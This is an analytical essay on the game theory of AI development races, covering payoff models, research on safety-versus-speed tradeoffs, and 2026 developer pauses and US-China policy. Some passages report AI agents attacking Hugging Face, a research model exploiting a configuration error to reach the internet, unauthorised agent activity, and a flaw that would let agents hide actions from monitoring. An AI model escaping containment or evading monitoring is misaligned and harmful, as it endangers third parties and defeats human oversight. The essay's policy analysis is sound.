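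If the danger comes from the most advanced system in existence, restraint differs from emission cuts because only the leader's restraint reduces the present danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms and measures danger by how far the more capable firm exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Suppose the leader's capability is 10, the other firm's is 8 and the threshold is 9. If the second firm stops, the present danger does not fall. If the leader stops, the threshold begins to catch up, but the gap can widen again once the second firm passes 10. Everyone's safety therefore depends on the firm least willing to stop.

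Even so, AI safety differs from the usual weakest-link problem in what a defector can gain. An islander who neglects one stretch of the dyke is flooded along with the neighbours and gains only the money saved. A developer that keeps working while others pause can take their customers, and a government that does so may gain a military advantage. Emission cuts can also send business abroad, but they seldom make a country fear how its competitors will use their advantage.

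## The view that AI restraint is closer to an arms race

A country that refuses to cut its emissions saves money and leaves everyone with a worse climate. A developer or state that refuses to hold back on AI may also get ahead, and its lead can harm those who did hold back. Developers and states may therefore race because they want the lead or fear someone else will get it.

That fear changes how players respond to one another. In the ten-country example, a country gains 16,200 by cutting its abatement from 400 units to 40, whatever the others do. In an arms race, a player has more reason to race if its rival is racing.

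### One race at different levels of risk

Suppose two players, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. If both race, neither gets ahead, so each again gets 5 before counting the risk. A player that races alone gets 8 and its rival gets 0. Each racer also adds a probability *p* of a disaster that costs both players 20. The table lists A's expected payoff first. (Adding the two probabilities slightly overstates the risk when both race.)

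| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | −20*p*, 8 − 20*p* |
| A races | 8 − 20*p*, −20*p* | 5 − 40*p*, 5 − 40*p* |

The added risk from racing always lowers A's payoff by 20*p*. If B holds back, A gains 3 by getting ahead, so A races when *p* is below 0.15. If B races, A gains 5 by keeping up, so A races when *p* is below 0.25.

When *p* is below 0.15, the game is a prisoners' dilemma. Between 0.15 and 0.25, it is an assurance game, in which each player will hold back if it trusts the other to. At 0.20, a player needs to be at least 50% sure that its rival will hold back, and at 0.16, at least 90% sure. Above 0.25, each player does best by holding back whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement.

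Players who disagree about *p* believe they are playing different games. If A thinks *p* is 0.05 and B thinks it is 0.20, A will race whatever B does. B would hold back if it expected A to do the same, but it expects A to race and so races too. By their own estimates, A can expect 3 and B −3, so both would prefer an enforceable agreement that gave each of them 5. If B instead put *p* at 0.30, it would hold back and let A get ahead. Two players who put *p* at 0.20 will still race if each believes the other puts it at 0.05.

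This may explain why writers describe the race so differently. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models a contest to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. In the example above, either title could be right, depending on *p*.

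A racer can harm its rival by adding risk and by gaining a lead. At a *p* of 0.10, A's decision to race alone lowers B's payoff by 2 through the added risk and by 5 through A's lead. The added risk resembles pollution, but the harm from the lead has no counterpart in the treaty models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the pressure to race into parts that come from impatience, the danger imposed on others, and the contest itself.

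### Giving up safety for speed

Developers can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
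3. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins the race.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. The winner gets 1 if its AI succeeds, and each loser gets 1 − *e*. In a disaster, everyone gets 0.

The parameter *e* measures enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, teams differ greatly in capability, so skimping on safety is less likely to change who wins.

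Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and would then face a greater risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or, if that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The formulas for this and two other cases give the following chances of disaster.

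| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | If teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Reducing enmity always makes the race safer, and reducing the number of teams usually does. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust and merging projects. But when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, having more teams makes the race safer. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

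Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. If two teams with an enmity of 1 both know that A's capability is 0.1 higher than B's, B has nothing to lose by abandoning all precautions. A can then stay ahead only by cutting its safety to 0.1.

### What rivals know about each other

In that model the highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed both assumptions for a race between two states. The state that performs better wins with probability

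1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state has a 73% chance of winning if *m* is 2 and a 99% chance if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety does more to improve a state's chances.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open races are safer than secret ones unless decisiveness is high. States that can see each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they find they are close.

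Free riding returns when the loser's development also adds to the danger, because a state's own precautions then do less to prevent a disaster but slow the state down just as much. If both states' development affects the danger equally, enmity is 1, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses half the safety it would choose if only the winner's development mattered. This holds as long as the state would have chosen less than complete safety in the winner-only case.

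Four historical cases illustrate how information about a rival's progress affects a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States knew it was close behind and hurried its own satellite programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without revealing how many it had, and the United States, fearing it was far behind, built its own quickly. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. Most countries stay out of the nuclear arms race because they know they are far behind. These cases fit the model, but they are too few to test it, and other explanations are easy to find. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, could hardly have afforded a nuclear programme even if they had known about the weapons.

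Knowing whether a rival has stopped may be more useful. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until they choose to stop for good. If each immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond the point where the extra profit no longer justifies the risk. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. But faster detection can backfire, because a firm may wait to see its rival stop before stopping itself. If each firm has enough doubt that the other is rational, neither will stop.

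In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues got a different result, partly because the teams in their model choose only once and can't use what they learn to reward restraint.

### Whether greater danger ends the race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* has ranges of risk similar to those in the two-player example. Its two firms always race when the danger is low and may either race or slow down when it is moderate. When the danger is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Faster progress in safety research favours slowing down, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

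Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) add a difference in capability between two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. This allows a further outcome, in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. They argue that a moratorium on superintelligence is becoming more plausible as people grow more worried, citing opinion polls and statements by scientists. But a government that shares these worries may be just as worried about losing to a rival.

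*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that players will race however large the catastrophe is. We can see why by changing the two-player example so that the probability of disaster is *p* whether one player races or both do. If B races, A now gets 5 − 20*p* by racing and −20*p* by holding back. The expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so A races however high *p* is. Mutual restraint is still possible when *p* is above 0.15, because neither player would then want to be the only racer, but however high *p* is, each has to trust the other to hold back.

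So it matters whether a second racer adds to the danger. It probably does if the main risk is that criminals will steal or misuse a system, since each new system gives them another opportunity. It may not if the first superintelligence would determine what happens to everyone.

Players can also race towards an outcome that is bad for all of them. In the original example, both players race when *p* is 0.14, and each has an expected payoff of −0.6. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. It also finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

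### When safety research fails to help

Making a technology safer can encourage players to use it more recklessly. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) call this risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In the two-player example, neither player races when *p* is 0.26. If safety research lowers *p* to 0.14, both race, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 28%. Further research that lowered *p* to 0.05 would reduce that chance to 10%. The research makes the world safer than this only if it lowers *p* much further or the players also agree to hold back.

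Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race is sometimes less dangerous than an uneven one. A laggard may gamble on an unsafe system if it is very hostile to the leader and capable enough to have some chance of winning. It has less need to gamble if it catches up.

A leader might therefore gain by helping its rival. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons can similarly get help with nuclear power. In the study of environmental treaties, this kind of exchange is called issue linkage.

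### How people behave in a race

In evolutionary models, players try different strategies and tend to copy those that do well, rather than calculating the best one. In *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and colleagues describe a race in which careful players spend resources on safety and move one step per round. Careless players move faster but may lose everything they have gained. At 1.5 steps per round, a careless player finishes a 100-step race in 67 rounds instead of 100. If two careful players would split the prize equally, a player does better by being careless against a careful rival as long as the chance of losing everything is below about a half.

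Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race with pairs of people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but each one raised the player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Their main prediction failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate measure of each person's attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The experimenters then looked for other patterns and found that a player was much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

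These findings support the idea that one player's racing provokes others to race, though Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned to test it. The setbacks harmed only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show whether people would be more careful if a disaster would hurt their rivals too.

### Changing the incentives

Askell and colleagues (2019) accept that competition can discourage caution, but argue that companies and governments can change the incentives. They identify several conditions that favour cooperation, most of which correspond to a payoff in the two-player example.

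| Change to the example | Racing is always best if *p* is below | Holding back is always best if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Each gets 6 instead of 5 if both hold back | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| A lone racer gets 7 instead of 8 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| A lone racer's rival gets 2 instead of 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A disaster costs each player 40 instead of 20 | 0.075 | 0.125 |

For example, joint research could make mutual restraint more valuable. Between the two limits, trust can be enough, and companies can build it by letting outsiders inspect their work. But a company can't increase its rivals' trust much if they can't check what it is doing.

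A country can also limit what it would lose by falling behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This resembles the fourth row, where a player has less to fear from a rival's lead.

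### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that states may restrain one another through threats. A state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for instance with a cyberattack. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and presents it as a description of a situation that may soon exist, not as a call to attack.

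At a *p* of 0.10, a lone racer in the two-player example can expect a payoff of 6, compared with 5 if it holds back. If successful sabotage would leave it with 1, it would hold back when it thought sabotage had more than a 20% chance of succeeding.

Its rival would also have a reason to carry out the threat. A trade ban hurts the countries that impose it, but a state that stops another state's project protects itself. If sabotage worked in time to remove both the risk and the lead, the rival would get 5 instead of −2. The threat is credible unless the rival expects to lose more from retaliation than the 7 it would gain.

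But sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict, and states could protect their projects against it. Sabotage is also hard to time. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, when it may not know how close its rival is. A state that overestimates its rival's progress could start an unnecessary conflict.

### Whether the winner gets a decisive lead

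All these arguments for racing depend on how much a lead is worth. If a lone racer got 6 instead of 8 and its rival got 3 instead of 0, racing would always be best only if *p* were below 0.05, and holding back would always be best if *p* were above 0.10. If getting ahead brought no advantage, any risk would be a reason to hold back.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in a state's own interest, because people may overestimate the benefit of winning and because a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race as well. There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive, since a rival might steal the system or build its own within months, and a country with nuclear submarines could still retaliate against an attack. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it could not make the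 Soviet Union do as it wished.

The main reply is that whoever leads in AI could widen that lead by using AI to do the research needed to build better AI. If that process were fast enough, an advantage of a few months could become too large for anyone to overcome. The American nuclear monopoly is a limited guide to this possibility because nuclear weapons could not be used to design better ones.

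But a larger prize can make racing more dangerous for the state that attempts it, because rivals that expect to lose everything have a reason to attack before it wins. According to Roussel and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a problem of trust rather than a prisoners' dilemma because of this danger of war and the risk of losing control of the AI. Believing that the prize is decisive can also make governments reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

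States can also race against a rival that is barely competing. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get one first, though Germany was nowhere near success. Some of the American project's physicists worried that the test might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known how far Germany was from succeeding.

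## Whether AI developers and governments behave like free riders or like rivals

Free riders and rivals may both refuse to hold back, but they should respond differently when somebody else does.

| | A free rider | A rival |
|---|---|---|
| If others hold back | Does no more than before | May hold back too |
| If others press on | Does no less than before | Presses on for fear of their lead |
| What it wants from others | More caution | No lead over it |

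Free riders and rivals would both take precautions that leave them better off, so taking such precautions isn't evidence of either behavior. Several developers slowed down in 2026, which allows a first test of whether developers behave like free riders or rivals.

### Is restraint conditional on rivals?

OpenAI paused training twice that year, apparently without waiting for others to do the same. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI pointed to the incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules.

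In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

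A selfish company might well have done the same, because a model that escapes can damage its developer's own systems and expose it to lawsuits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Reducing that risk is worth an eleven-day delay even to a company that considers only its own interests.

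Anthropic's first pledge to slow down was explicitly conditional on every rival doing the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, which had criticised the pledge in June. By the autumn Anthropic was taking steps without that condition. It delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called the delay "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

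Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect its weights from theft, which is a private motive. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing one model ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% when it announced the delay, but the rise may have had little to do with caution, because a stock index was adding the company that day. Still, the prospectus is evidence that the delay was real, because a company can face legal action for false statements to investors. In it, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

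Anthropic made a larger sacrifice when it held back Mythos, one of its most capable models, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so. If he is right, Anthropic accepted the loss that a rival should fear most. But the estimate is his own, and a company may also benefit from withholding a product that criminals could use.

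Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. So Anthropic has committed on its own to about a fifth of the wait it would like everyone to adopt. A free rider would leave such a gap because most of the benefit of waiting goes to others, but a rival would also leave one if it feared being overtaken.

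The steps taken so far slightly favour the free-rider view, since developers took them without waiting for others and most of the steps brought a private benefit. A better test would be a system that was safe for its developer and customers but dangerous to other people. If the developer held it back until a competitor released something similar and then released it too, that would be strong evidence of rivalry.

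### Do actors ask for reciprocity?

In public, developers sound more like rivals who would slow down together than like free riders. The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July cited pressure not to slow down alone. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to its employees'. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own. Amodei argued that by coordinating, developers could gain time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

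Outlook India reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and said his company would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay, but thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Altman's pledge looks like the matching that an assurance game predicts. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and a company that expected to behave well anyway might welcome them as a way to reassure customers.

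Evaluators have since had less access than the pledges suggested, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One reason is that companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August to October, but Tech Trenches reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A competitor that can't see whether a company has slowed down has little reason to slow down too.

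Competitors that agree to delay their products may also break competition law, since the arrangement can resemble a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. On 30 November OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, the statement had no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement, so a company could endorse it without changing its behaviour.

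Amodei thinks AI companies can improve one another's conduct without an agreement. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he tells them to mention this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. If good recruits prefer careful developers, a developer gains by being careful first and loses staff by free riding. This "Race to the Top" resembles catalytic cooperation on the climate. But Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Thezvi adds that candidates may exaggerate how much a safety practice mattered to them because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

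A full pause is a harder test of what developers want. Amodei calls one "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If so, his objection is about trust and enforcement; if not, he would reject even a perfectly enforced treaty, and he disagrees with supporters of a pause partly about how large the risk is.

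Companies can also ask for reciprocity through a law that binds their competitors. Anthropic's public and private requests have differed. In a November essay, Amodei called for waiting periods, independent audits and government power to block unsafe models. In October, journalists obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic official soon said the company would revise that part. A law that imposes fixed costs may suit a rich incumbent better than a company trying to catch up, so support for regulation is not necessarily a sacrifice.

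At a November summit in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A free rider would be happy for other countries to accept strict rules. Trump objects to rules for anyone, which is more like an oil exporter who doesn't want a climate treaty to succeed. Xi's position is also what one would expect from a rival, since rules that slowed the leader would help a state that is behind catch up, but he may be sincerely worried about safety.

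The evidence suggests that AI developers and governments behave more like rivals than free riders, though this is clearer for governments than for companies. Most of the evidence consists of statements, which both can make without acting on them. An offer with terms that others could check, such as a promise to wait 60 days if two named competitors did the same, would be stronger evidence.

### How many actors must take part?

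A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead. If the leading American companies are as close as Amodei says, none of them can delay for long without being overtaken, but an agreement among a few of them could allow a longer delay. How much longer would depend on the developers that did not join.

Some of those developers publish their models' weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that roughly matched one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Anyone could download the weights, and DeepSeek could not recall them. If open models trail the frontier by a few months, a group of leading companies can postpone a danger by at most those few months, unless they use the time to prepare defences or the followers slow down too.

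If the leaders paused, the followers might slow down too, which would be the reverse of leakage. Some followers learn from the leaders' published research or train their models on the answers of the leaders' models, a method called distillation, so a pause would leave them with less to copy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation and restrictions on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These would lengthen the lead, so the leaders would lose less by pausing. However, a rival would want the same measures even without a pause.

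Amodei also argues that well-made AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against badly made or misused ones. If so, the leaders should not stop while careless developers catch up, and it matters less whether every developer takes part. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent goes further, saying that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, though he also thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. The few leading companies may therefore be enough for a short delay, but lasting restraint would need many more. OpenAI's pauses were too short to show whether followers slow down when a leader does. A pause of several months by all the leading companies would be much more informative.

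### Is the danger point known?

Developers disagree about how close they are to a dangerous level of capability, and some doubt that there is a single such level. In September 2026 Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast put the chance that machines would outperform people at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey predates the systems that alarmed Amodei, and many respondents may have changed their minds since.

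Even the present speed of progress is uncertain. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Progress that would have taken two years at the old speed would take about 18 months at the low end of that range and eight months at the high end.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. He had taken Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing to 50, but he thinks the 14-day wait is equivalent to slowing to about 85. Even if six more generations of models followed once self-improvement took off, which he considers an optimistic assumption, waiting 14 days for each would add up to only 84 days.

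Amodei holds that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrict their systems, rather than on a fixed danger point, so slowing down is useful because it gives them time to do this work. But developers still have to judge when their precautions are sufficient, and competition gives them a reason to be lenient.

Judging by the threshold experiments, this much uncertainty supports the free-rider view, but only weakly, because nobody knows whether the risk from AI has a threshold. Regulators could help by choosing a measurable limit, as governments did with 2°C of warming. Amodei wants a government agency to set such limits and have the power to block models that exceed them without matching safeguards. Developers' behaviour just below an official limit would show whether they feared the penalty, the danger from AI or competition from other developers.

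### What states have built

Governments have made rules for AI at several levels, much as Ostrom recommended for the climate. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks if they sell in Europe. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Because these laws bind every company they cover, a developer doesn't have to trust its competitors to volunteer. But companies can meet the requirements merely on paper. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document for SB 53 while keeping a separate policy.

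The American government has relied more on voluntary promises. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators. He also wants a federal law that sets a "floor" states can exceed and doesn't protect companies from lawsuits just because they comply with it. According to Tech Trenches, he named no bill or sponsor for the waiting period in his essay.

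Talks between the United States and China have produced less. After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The leaders met on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session.

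After the summit, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government is likely to want a machine to start a war on its behalf, so they may have promised only what they already intended to do. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. Warning each other of accidents also helps both countries and requires little of either. Barrett's theory predicts agreements of this kind.

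The same week brought clearer evidence of rivalry. On 16 November the United States announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. A government worried only about what it would lose by being cautious would have no reason to slow another country's progress, unless it thought that country's systems were especially dangerous. If either government accepted a verified limit on its own frontier systems in return for a verified limit on the other's, that would be good evidence that rivals can cooperate.

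### Whether chips could buy safety

Chips seem well suited to issue linkage, because a seller can withhold them from one country while supplying another. The United States could offer China more advanced chips in return for inspections or safety tests. Its present controls instead restrict chips to preserve a lead, and no safety measure by China would lift them. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, but only once they are no longer the most advanced.

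According to Thezvi, Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. The version of the Chip Security bill introduced in 2025 would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. The bill would not create a bargain over chips, but it could make one easier to enforce, because the seller could check whether the buyer had moved the chips.

The bargain might also be hard to make. Bessent says China has placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, while it tries to develop its own. An offer of chips is worth less to a country that wants to stop depending on foreign ones. More advanced chips would also help China build the AI systems that the United States wants to stay ahead of. Members of the Montreal Protocol did not face this problem, because they could sell refrigerator chemicals to a country that joined without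 fearing what it would do with them.

Access to customers may be easier to use as leverage. The EU already requires developers who sell in its market to meet safety duties, and both American and Chinese developers want to sell there. This gives the EU some influence over companies it could not otherwise regulate, though less over systems they use only in their own laboratories.
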